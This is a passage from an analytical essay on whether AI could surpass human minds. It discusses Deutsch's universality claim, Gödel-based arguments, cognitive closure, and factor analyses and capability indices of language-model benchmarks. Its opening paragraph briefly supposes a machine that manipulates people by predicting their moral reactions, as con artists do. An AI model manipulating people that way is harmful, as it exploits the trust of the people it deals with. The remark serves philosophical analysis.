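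A weakness in some other field could still matter if people found a way to exploit it, as amateurs can exploit KataGo's blind spot. Davis suggests that poor moral understanding could be one such weakness, because a machine that seemed completely amoral would be bad at manipulating people. A master manipulator would therefore need a good understanding of what we consider right and wrong. But it would need only to predict our moral reactions, as successful con artists do, and that is a different skill from answering moral questions well.

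## Whether human minds are already universal

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are already "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. On his view, a machine could think faster than us or remember more, but it could never understand something that humans in principle cannot. Arguments about how fast machines could pull ahead of us assume that there is a level above the human one, and Deutsch denies that this is true of understanding.

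### Universal computers

Deutsch's argument starts from a result about computers that Turing proved in 1936. Turing described an imaginary machine, modelled on a person calculating with pencil and paper. It reads one symbol at a time from a long tape, looks up what to do in a table of rules, writes a symbol, and moves one square along. Different tables make the machine do different tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting names. Turing proved that one such machine can do the work of any other if the other machine's table is first written on its tape. A machine that can do this is called a universal computer. Every phone is one, apart from its limited memory, which is why the same phone can play chess and work out a tax bill.

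The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can carry out any "effective" method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an effective method is a finite set of exact instructions that a person can carry out with only pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. If followed without error, it always gives the result in a finite number of steps. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because "method" is an informal idea, but the best-known attempts to make the idea precise have all produced the same set of calculations.

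The Church-Turing thesis is about methods, so it leaves open whether brains do something that no list of instructions captures. Deutsch fills this gap with a physical principle he proposed in 1985, that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. If he is right, a computer could in principle simulate a human brain or any other thinking thing.

### Deutsch's argument

A person can also follow a Turing machine's rules by hand, so a person with unlimited paper and time is a universal computer. It seems to follow that we can compute whatever a superintelligence can, only more slowly.

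Deutsch thinks understanding takes more than computing power, since a laptop is a universal computer but explains nothing. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He thinks this ability became universal in a single jump, as writing did. A script with a picture for each word needs a new sign for every new word, while an alphabet can already spell new words. On this view, once our ancestors could explain anything much at all, they needed no new mental abilities to explain black holes.

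DYEL's *Universal explainers*, a podcast site's summary of the idea, adds that people differ in speed, memory and inclination, but any person could in principle understand whatever another does. The evidence for g doesn't refute this, because mental tests measure what people manage in an hour or two, while Deutsch's claim assumes unlimited time. That also makes it hard to think of a test that would refute the claim.

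Whether human minds are universal also depends on what counts as help. A review of the book on the website Fourmilab says that humans can in principle explain everything, either by persisting or by building tools, which the reviewer takes to include scientific instruments and "perhaps our own intellectually transcendent descendents". Including descendants undermines the argument, because if we needed them to do the explaining, they rather than we would be the universal explainers.

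### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Two leading AI researchers argued in public about a similar claim in December 2025. Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. His example was chess, which he thinks humans play badly because we lack the speed and memory to explore many sequences of moves.

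Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and large AI models "approximate Turing Machines". He thought it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747.

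LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words, according to a report on Webull. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning it can compute whatever a Turing machine can, but said it is highly inefficient at most computational problems when resources are limited.

He also used a calculation to argue that human brains can embody only a minute fraction of possible visual tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. He treated each fibre as either on or off, and a visual task as any rule that assigns yes or no to each pattern of signals. Two fibres give four patterns and so 2^4, or 16, possible rules. A million fibres give 2^(2^1,000,000) rules. If the brain has 10^14 connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains, far fewer than the number of possible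 rules.

The arithmetic is right, but no machine that anyone could build would do noticeably better than a brain by this measure. Describing a typical rule of this kind takes 2^1,000,000 bits, a number with about 301,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. Nearly all of these rules are also noise, like most of the strings behind the No Free Lunch theorem, so nobody would want to learn them.

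LeCun's point about efficiency is much stronger. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues later repeated it in a reply to Hassabis and to Elon Musk, who had sided with Hassabis. They say it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing complete, and that it would make little difference if they were, because with finite memory, time and attention we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

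Hassabis seems to be right in theory, but being a universal computer is a very low standard. The blogger niplav suggests that even a tulip could execute any program if its surroundings were arranged exactly right, by growing in the right directions and knocking things over. The tulip would need someone to arrange those surroundings, but the human also needs someone to supply unlimited pens and paper. Universality therefore can't be what makes people intelligent, and it wouldn't be what made a machine their equal.

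### Following the steps

Suppose a machine carries out 10^15 steps a second, and a person works through the same steps by hand at one a second without sleeping. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the person needs about 32 million years to follow what the machine did in one second. If a language model performs a trillion operations for each word it writes, the person would need about 32,000 years to work through one word. Memory is a problem too. A trillion characters, at 5,000 to a page, fill 200 million pages. Printed on both sides of ordinary paper, they would make a stack about 10 kilometres high.

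Deutsch can accept all this, since he allows that machines could be faster and have more memory. But Good and Bostrom define superintelligence by what a mind does. A machine that finishes in a second what would take us 32 million years outperforms us by any ordinary standard. Even if every human is a universal explainer, machines could still exceed the best human in every field.

It is also doubtful that a person who followed every step would understand the result. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with the story of a man in a room who knows no Chinese. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he passes back the symbols that a rulebook prescribes. His answers might satisfy a native speaker, but he has no idea what they mean. Searle used the story to argue that computers don't understand either, which many philosophers dispute. Some say that the man and rulebook together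 understand Chinese even though the man does not. That reply doesn't help Deutsch, whose argument requires the human to understand.

The Church-Turing thesis supports the same conclusion. Its fourth condition is that a person needs no insight to carry out a method, so a person's ability to carry out any such method is no evidence that they will gain insight.

Deutsch's better defence is that understanding doesn't require following every step. To add the numbers from 1 to 100, one can do 99 additions, or notice that the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, which gives 5,050. The second way is shorter and explains the answer. A superintelligence might likewise find us a short explanation of what it first worked out at length.

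But some results may have no short explanation. A person who read a page a minute for eight hours a day would finish about nine million pages in 50 years. If the shortest explanation of some fact ran to a billion pages, no one could read it in a lifetime, let alone hold enough of it in mind to see why the fact was true. Deutsch would say we could lengthen our lives and enlarge our memories. Perhaps we could, but then the claim is about what people might become rather than about the best human minds we know.

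### Bostrom's three forms

The answer to the same question also determines whether Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence are really different. Speed superintelligence is a faster mind, and collective superintelligence is a large group of minds. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines the third form, quality superintelligence, as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

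According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom explains the third, quality superintelligence, by comparing its advantage over us to our advantage over other animals, or to the advantage of a person with some mental capability over someone who lacks it. He estimates that electronic components can work about ten million times faster than neurons.

Even if a human with enough time can compute anything, a quality superintelligence need not be merely a very fast human. Bostrom requires only that humans can't do its work in practice, even if they could do it in 32 million years.

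Improving a method is also different from running it faster. Sorting a million names by comparing every name with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting method needs about 20 million. A computer using the good method would finish 25 times sooner than a computer that was a thousand times faster but compared every pair. In the same way, a mind with better ideas could beat a much faster mind without them. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge made this point in 1993 by asking whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever add up to human insight. Deutsch could reply that dogs never made the jump to universality. His view implies that speed cannot substitute for quality in a mind that has not made the jump, but is the only thing left to improve in one that has.

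Bostrom allows that each form could eventually produce the others. He separates "direct reach", the tasks a system can do itself, from "indirect reach", which includes the tasks it could do by building something better. The three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach. For example, a fast mind could use its extra time to invent the good sorting method.

Google DeepMind's 2026 paper *From AGI to ASI* suggests that a large group of human-level AIs could be superhuman even if no member was. The Japanese technology writer Isshiki (2026), in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」*, describes the paper's thought experiment, in which AI models reach human level and then stop improving, while the effective computing power available to run them continues to grow tenfold a year. Developers who could run 1,000 copies at first could run 100 million after five years.

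One of them, Alexander Lerchner, also proposes a limit to this. He doubts that a model trained only on what people knew before Newton could arrive at general relativity, because it would lack necessary concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. Additional copies of the model would start with the same gap. But people in the 1600s had that gap too, and their successors filled it in about 250 years of argument and experiment. That suggests that many minds, given time, can make up for missing concepts, though slowly.

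### Limits of kind

Some philosophers think humans could never answer certain questions, however much time they had. In 1989 Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure". A type of mind is closed to some property of the world if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that property. A monkey can't form the concept of an electron, although electrons are real and nothing about them is magical. McGinn thinks we are in the same position with consciousness. We can observe our experiences only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and he sees no way for us to form the concept that would connect the two.

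Noam Chomsky, the American linguist, made a similar distinction in the 1970s between problems, which our minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which it must turn right at every junction with a prime number. Chomsky argues that the biological structure that makes us good at some things must make us bad at others. An embryo that develops into a bird can't also develop into a fish, and he sees no reason why minds should be different.

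Deutsch replies that something could be beyond us in only two ways. We might lack the speed or memory to understand it, but computers can supply both. Or it might stay beyond us even with that help, but he thinks believing this means believing in a realm that only superhumans can explain, which is no better than believing in the supernatural. Things in that realm could also affect the world we know, so we would have no right to trust our explanations of anything.

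The second half of this reply seems too hasty. Electrons constantly affect a monkey's world, yet a monkey can learn that branches break under its weight without understanding electrons. McGinn also does not appeal to the supernatural, because he thinks the link between brain and mind is an ordinary natural fact that another kind of mind might understand. Deutsch could answer that such a mind would be a physical system, so a computer could simulate it and a person could follow the simulation. But that answer works only if following the steps amounts to understanding.

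McGinn and Chomsky also face a difficulty, because nobody can tell in advance whether a question is a mystery or just an unsolved problem. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we would never learn what the stars are made of. Within 30 years, chemists were working it out from starlight. Comte was wrong about which observations were possible, not about human concepts, so the case isn't decisive, but it is a reason to be slow to call anything beyond human understanding.

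If human minds have limits of this kind, quality superintelligence is more likely to be possible, because a machine built differently might lack them. The same limits might also make it hard for us to recognise such a machine's superiority. If it produced a theory of consciousness, we could test the theory's predictions but might never understand why they came true.

### Gödel's theorem

Deutsch holds that no machine can surpass our understanding because brains and computers are the same kind of thing. In *Minds, machines and Gödel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued instead that minds are not machines, and reached the more sweeping conclusion that no machine can fully match one.

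His argument uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, exact enough for a machine to check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any formal system S that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to build a sentence G that in effect means "S does not prove G". If S proved G, then G would be false and S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it doesn't prove G, which makes G true.

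Lucas's argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that some machine can produce every arithmetical truth that a human mathematician can. The machine follows fixed rules, so there is a formal system S whose theorems are exactly the statements it produces.
2. If S is consistent, the machine can't produce S's Gödel sentence, G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine can't, which contradicts the supposition.

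Adding G to the machine's axioms does not escape the argument, because the new system has a Gödel sentence of its own. Even a machine that adds an infinite series of Gödel sentences has a further one that is missing from the series.

The usual objection is to the third step. The mathematician can see only that if S is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too, for any ordinary system of arithmetic. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. But by assumption, S captures the mathematician's own arithmetical reasoning, and by Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If we are such systems, we can't prove our own consistency either, so we have no advantage over the machine.

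The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out several answers that Lucas gave. He granted that people contradict themselves but said that these are mistakes, which we correct when we notice them. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would assert every statement, and we don't. But we could have a contradiction hidden in our beliefs and never derive anything from it, so this shows at most that we handle contradictions sensibly. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, thought his axioms were secure until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Lucas also pointed out that mathematicians have proved ordinary arithmetic consistent from outside, using stronger assumptions. But those assumptions need to be consistent too, and it isn't clear how people could check all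 of their own assumptions from outside.

Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, goes further and argues that Lucas's way of defeating machines leads to inconsistency. It leads at least to error, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, which is then false. Lucas would assert some falsehoods if he asserted the Gödel sentence of every machine he met, so he has to answer only the consistent ones, and no general procedure can pick them out.

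Paul Benacerraf raised another problem in 1967. To write down a system's Gödel sentence, one has to know what the system is. Human reasoning might follow rules so complicated that we could never identify them, in which case we would be machines that couldn't find their own Gödel sentence. Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel privately favoured the first possibility.

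In 1994, the physicist Roger Penrose tried to avoid Benacerraf's problem by giving an argument that doesn't require anyone to identify the rules. Suppose I am some system F. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, and if I am F, my reasoning is just that of F′. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

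Chalmers considers the claim to know one's own soundness the weakest point, and argues that it leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not one is a machine. Mathematicians' past errors also give reason to doubt it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error for 11 years. Penrose replies that only "unassailable" beliefs have to be sound, and that mathematicians can correct the rest. The computer scientist Drew McDermott finds this too vague, and it is hard to see how to tell an unassailable belief from one that nobody has refuted yet. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) offers a newer argument that uses Turing machines instead of Gödel's theorem, but it too assumes a form of soundness.

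Even if Lucas were right, machines might still do better than us at almost all of mathematics. He said he had not shown the mind to be "uniformly better" than a machine, only better in one respect, which differs for each machine. A second machine could share that advantage, since with the consistency of S among its axioms it can prove G as easily as Lucas can. People have similar limits. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can assert without contradiction.

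Penrose thinks that quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, let brains do something no computer can. Many physicists and neuroscientists doubt this, partly because the brain is too warm for delicate quantum effects to last. But if he were right, engineers could in principle build devices that use the same physics, and his argument would give no reason to think that such devices would stop at the human level.

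## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

Psychologists discovered g by giving many people many tests. Researchers have done the same with language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. If a model that is good at one thing is usually good at everything else, progress in maths and programming may carry over to fields where ability is harder to measure, such as philosophy and poetry. If not, developers may have to work on each ability separately, and machines could be far ahead of us in some fields for years while trailing in others.

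### The factor studies

Ilić and Gignac studied the largest group of models, downloading scores for 3,862 of them from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variations on one another, so counting them all would have given those models too much weight. Ilić and Gignac tried three ways of removing near-copies and got much the same results each time. The strictest compared names and sizes and left 591 models. The 12 tests covered reasoning, knowledge, reading and maths. Scores on all of them were positively correlated (a positive manifold), and one factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, according to Krakauer.

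In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

Krakauer had complete scores for only 19 models on five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent in human test batteries. On these benchmarks, a single dimension therefore explains a much larger share of the differences between models than it usually does between people on human tests.

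He argues that this general factor has since weakened. To show this, he dropped the science benchmark and grouped the models by release date.

| Release date | Models | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The fall to 64 per cent is almost worthless as evidence. Once we subtract the average, four models can differ in only three independent ways, so even random scores on four benchmarks would give the first component about 60 per cent of the variance on average. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor, and no second factor in any larger group passed his comparison with randomly shuffled scores.

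With the science benchmark included, the first component's share fell from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third. That is better evidence, but each figure comes from only seven models, and a correlation of 0.8 among seven models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.97. Saturation could also lower the share. When the best models all score above 90 per cent on a benchmark, the remaining differences come largely from luck and faulty questions, so they correlate only weakly with scores on other benchmarks.

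Krakauer also finds signs of trade-offs. After he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and he concludes that gains in one ability come partly at the expense of others. But removing a factor that weights all the tests about equally amounts to measuring each model's scores against its own average. A model above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this alone makes the correlations average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. Individual pairs may still be informative. For example, competition maths and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming.

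Standard benchmarks may also be too alike to show how many abilities there are. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker completes an abstract pattern. In the second test, they search boxes for hidden tokens. In the third, they work out a rule for sorting cards and have to notice when it changes. Across ten models, average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on 11 standard benchmarks.

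Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, however, correlated with the standard benchmarks at only 0.09. With about ten models tested, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.7. Still, the low figure is striking because psychologists regard Raven's matrices as one of the better measures of g in people.

Other analyses have found more than one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 study that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes such differences in results partly to the choice of tests, because psychologists spent decades assembling test batteries that cover most of human intelligence, and nobody has done the same for machines.

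### Why the scores rise together

Benchmark scores rise together partly because models improve over time. Among children aged 3 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, if a steady trend over time accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in each of two benchmarks, their scores will correlate at 0.6 even if nothing else connects them. Krakauer found that release date accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in each of his five benchmarks. When he subtracted the trend, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Later models therefore tend to score higher on all five benchmarks, but models from the same period also tend to be strong or weak on all of them.

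Differences in size probably explain some of the remaining correlation. Developers release small, cheap models alongside large, expensive ones. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, had higher general scores, though with diminishing returns. A general factor could therefore reflect how much developers spend, since spending more can improve several separate abilities at once.

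Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and most use the same basic type of neural network. As with abilities that all people share, these shared features contribute to a general factor only if some models benefit from them more than others. One developer might clean the text more carefully and so improve its model's performance in history, law and biology together. A model may also have seen the test questions during training. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor measures intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

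How similar two benchmarks are seems to matter less to their correlation than one might expect. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, sorts benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation between rankings is 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a long range of release dates will show higher correlations, as in Krakauer's data. Nearly all of these benchmarks have answers that are easy to mark, so the correlations provide little evidence about poetry or ethics.

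Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations for why models' scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want models that can do many things. It is hard to tell from standard benchmarks which explanation is right, since scores would rise together in either world.

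Epoch examined the variation in scores that the general factor left unexplained. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component accounted for only about half the variance, much less than in the studies with fewer or older benchmarks. A second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at computer tasks with many steps, but weak at vision and at FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

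That is weak evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer work, and its models became excellent at those without becoming exceptional at advanced maths. A better test would use unusual benchmarks that no developer had prepared for. Picture puzzles may have been such a benchmark, which would explain why scores on them correlated so poorly with the rest. Epoch points out that this is difficult to test, because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training and because benchmarks that top models fail attract more attention than those on which they do as well as expected.

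If the contingent view is right, machines will improve fastest where developers can easily produce training tasks and mark the answers. A program can check a proof or run code, but nobody has a comparable way to mark a sonnet. Machines could still surpass us at writing sonnets, but progress in maths would give us little reason to expect it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Whatever the cause, the correlations among models are strong enough for researchers to build a useful single scale for them. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they tested on 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. Since most models have taken only a few of the benchmarks, simply averaging their scores would reward those that took easy ones. Ho and colleagues instead estimate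 how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, using the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent.

Suppose that α is 1 for two benchmarks. Model A has taken only the easier one and scored 50 per cent, and model B has taken only the harder one and scored 88 per cent. A third model scored 88 per cent on the easier and 50 per cent on the harder. A score of 88 per cent means that a model's capability is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. The third model is therefore 2 units above A, and B is 2 units above the third model, so B is 4 units above A. The formula predicts that A would score 12 per cent on the harder test and B 98 per cent on the easier.

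The real calculation does this for all the models and benchmarks at once and finds the best-fitting values. Adding the same constant to every C and D would leave the fit unchanged, as would stretching the scale and reducing each α to match. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch's published index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, lists it at 167.

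The index's zero is arbitrary, like that of degrees Celsius, so an 11 per cent higher score doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra is 11 per cent more capable than GPT-5. Even the gaps between models' scores are meaningful only if the formula's S-shaped curve is right. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ for this reason.

Ho and colleagues have some evidence from outside the index. A model's score on their scale predicts fairly well how long a task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task. They also say that models' abilities can't really be reduced to one number, and that they used one for simplicity.

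For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for about 81 per cent of the variance on average. Exceptions include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

These exceptions matter because the formula implies that a model with a higher C than another has a higher expected score on every benchmark. This is roughly true of models from different years, but less true of rival models released at about the same time, when their developers have different priorities.

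### Adding people to the index

The formula fails when it is applied to people as well as models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The formula cannot fit these results because it gives each test-taker a single capability, and the test-taker with the higher capability always has the higher expected score on both benchmarks.

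So models and people can each have a general factor without there being a common scale for both.

The Lab replaced the index with four abilities, which predicted scores left out of the calculation much better than one did. It named them after the benchmarks that depend on them most. At the end of August 2026, the best models compared with people as follows:

| Ability | Position of the best models |
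|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every group of people |
| Long practical tasks | About level with skilled non-specialists |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, as no current model has taken the main ones |

The first result came from a benchmark of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, on which experts scored 43 per cent and the best model 81 per cent. Even this result is less impressive than it sounds, because such tests, as the Lab notes, measure breadth of recall across a field more than the ability to do science. A chemist who has spent 20 years on one family of reactions will miss many questions about other families and may still be the person most likely to discover a new reaction.

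The human comparisons also rest on little data. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist. The calculation did not settle on one answer until the Lab added assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as non-specialists at everything. Even then, four of ten runs gave a different answer for some groups. In those runs, the best models were still below average adults at abstract puzzles.

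Models may also do badly on different versions of a test than people do, and a total score would hide this. Haznitrama and colleagues compared how ten models and a small group of volunteers did on different versions of their tests. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse on roughly the same versions as the volunteers. The other eight models showed either no relation or a negative one, which means a model tended to do relatively well where people struggled.

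### One score from an uneven profile

Some researchers want a single number anyway for how close machines are to human-level intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They scored ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence out of 10 points each and added up the scores.

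| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 gets full marks in maths and none for storing new memories, which they describe as the ability to keep learning new information. The scale can't show whether a machine exceeds the best humans, and they don't intend it to, because no ability can earn more than 10 points. A model that knew more facts than anyone who has ever lived would score the same for general knowledge as a well-read adult.

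Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the points, because doing so lets a strength make up for a severe weakness. He thinks a general mind needs a reasonable level of every essential ability, since weak memory, for example, also limits reasoning. He therefore uses a family of averages called generalised means. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

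When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. Lower values of p give more weight to low scores. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At −1 it is the harmonic mean. As p falls toward negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one machine scores 90, 90 and 10 on three abilities, and another scores 60 on all three.

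| | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven machine | 90, 90, 10 | 63 | 43 |
| Even machine | 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 |

The uneven machine scores higher than the even one on the arithmetic mean but lower on the geometric mean. The ranking reverses when p is about 0.8, so even an average slightly stricter than the arithmetic mean puts the even machine ahead.

The better mean depends on what the machine is for. If each score is the percentage chance of success at a task that uses only that ability, and the three kinds of task are equally common, the uneven machine completes 63 per cent of them and the even machine 60 per cent. But if every task needs all three abilities, and success at each is independent, the uneven machine completes only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8 per cent, while the even machine completes 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. Real work includes both kinds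 of task. A weak memory hardly matters when a model answers a single question, but it could ruin a year-long research project.

Fourati applied his averages to GPT-5, using an earlier set of scores that total 58 instead of 57. The arithmetic mean is 58 per cent, the geometric mean 16 per cent and the harmonic mean 0. He proposes averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24 per cent.

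The figure of 16 is an artefact of how Fourati handles a zero. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing memories, and a geometric mean that includes a 0 is 0, so he replaces the 0 with a tiny positive number. With the scores in the table of ten abilities, a replacement of one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15 per cent, while one thousandth gives about 31 per cent, though no test of memory could distinguish those two levels. His combined figure of 24 per cent partly depends on the same choice.

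In support of the 24 per cent figure, Fourati notes that it is closer than 58 per cent to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model got about 10 and 18 per cent. But percentages on different tests need not match, and an easier set of puzzles could have produced scores closer to 58 per cent.

Disagreements of this kind affect public claims about AGI, such as the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform educated adults at many tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones (2026) found in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a definition based on performance supported this claim, while definitions based on human psychology or on the speed of learning did not. He did the scoring alone, so the result needs checking, but it is consistent with systems having uneven abilities, which can meet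 one definition and fall short of another.

We don't need to choose an average when one machine dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every ability. It is then at least as good on every generalised mean, and on any other overall measure that never falls when an ability score rises. In the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so we can call it better overall without deciding how much a point of memory should count. But dominance can't rank the uneven machine against the even one, and it probably can't rank Claude against its closest rivals either.

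### Comparing machines with a sample of people

Google DeepMind has proposed a method that keeps the whole profile of a system's abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten mental faculties that psychologists and neuroscientists consider important. Eight are basic: perception, generating speech and other outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, and control functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social understanding, combine several of these. One of the researchers is Shane Legg, who proposed the universal measure of intelligence with Hutter.

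Researchers have proposed testing machines and people on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The tasks would be kept secret so that no model could have seen the answers, and an independent group would check the results. For each faculty, the researchers would report the percentage of people the machine outperformed. A machine might, for example, beat 95 per cent of them at reasoning and 20 per cent at learning.

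This improves on marking machines out of 10 because it shows which people the machine outperforms. But the sample would consist of adults with at least a secondary education, chosen to represent the wider population, so it can't represent the best minds. If a machine beat 99 per cent of a billion people at reasoning, about ten million people would still reason as well or better. If we count 100 of those billion people as the world's best mathematicians, a random sample of 1,000 has about one chance in 10,000 of including any of them.

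Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to cover the full range of human ability, and say that even a machine in the top 1 per cent on all ten faculties would need further study. Hardly any person would be in the top 1 per cent on all ten.

A faculty, such as memory, also differs from a field, such as poetry. Someone can have excellent attention, memory and reasoning and never write a good poem. Burnell and colleagues leave creativity off their list because it is hard to define and measure separately, although they include some of the abilities it draws on, such as mental flexibility. To compare a machine with the best poet, we would have to compare their poems.

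### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

Profiles of AI systems quickly go out of date. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, released *ARC-AGI-3*. Its small, game-like environments come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes. The foundation reported that people could solve every environment, while the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent.

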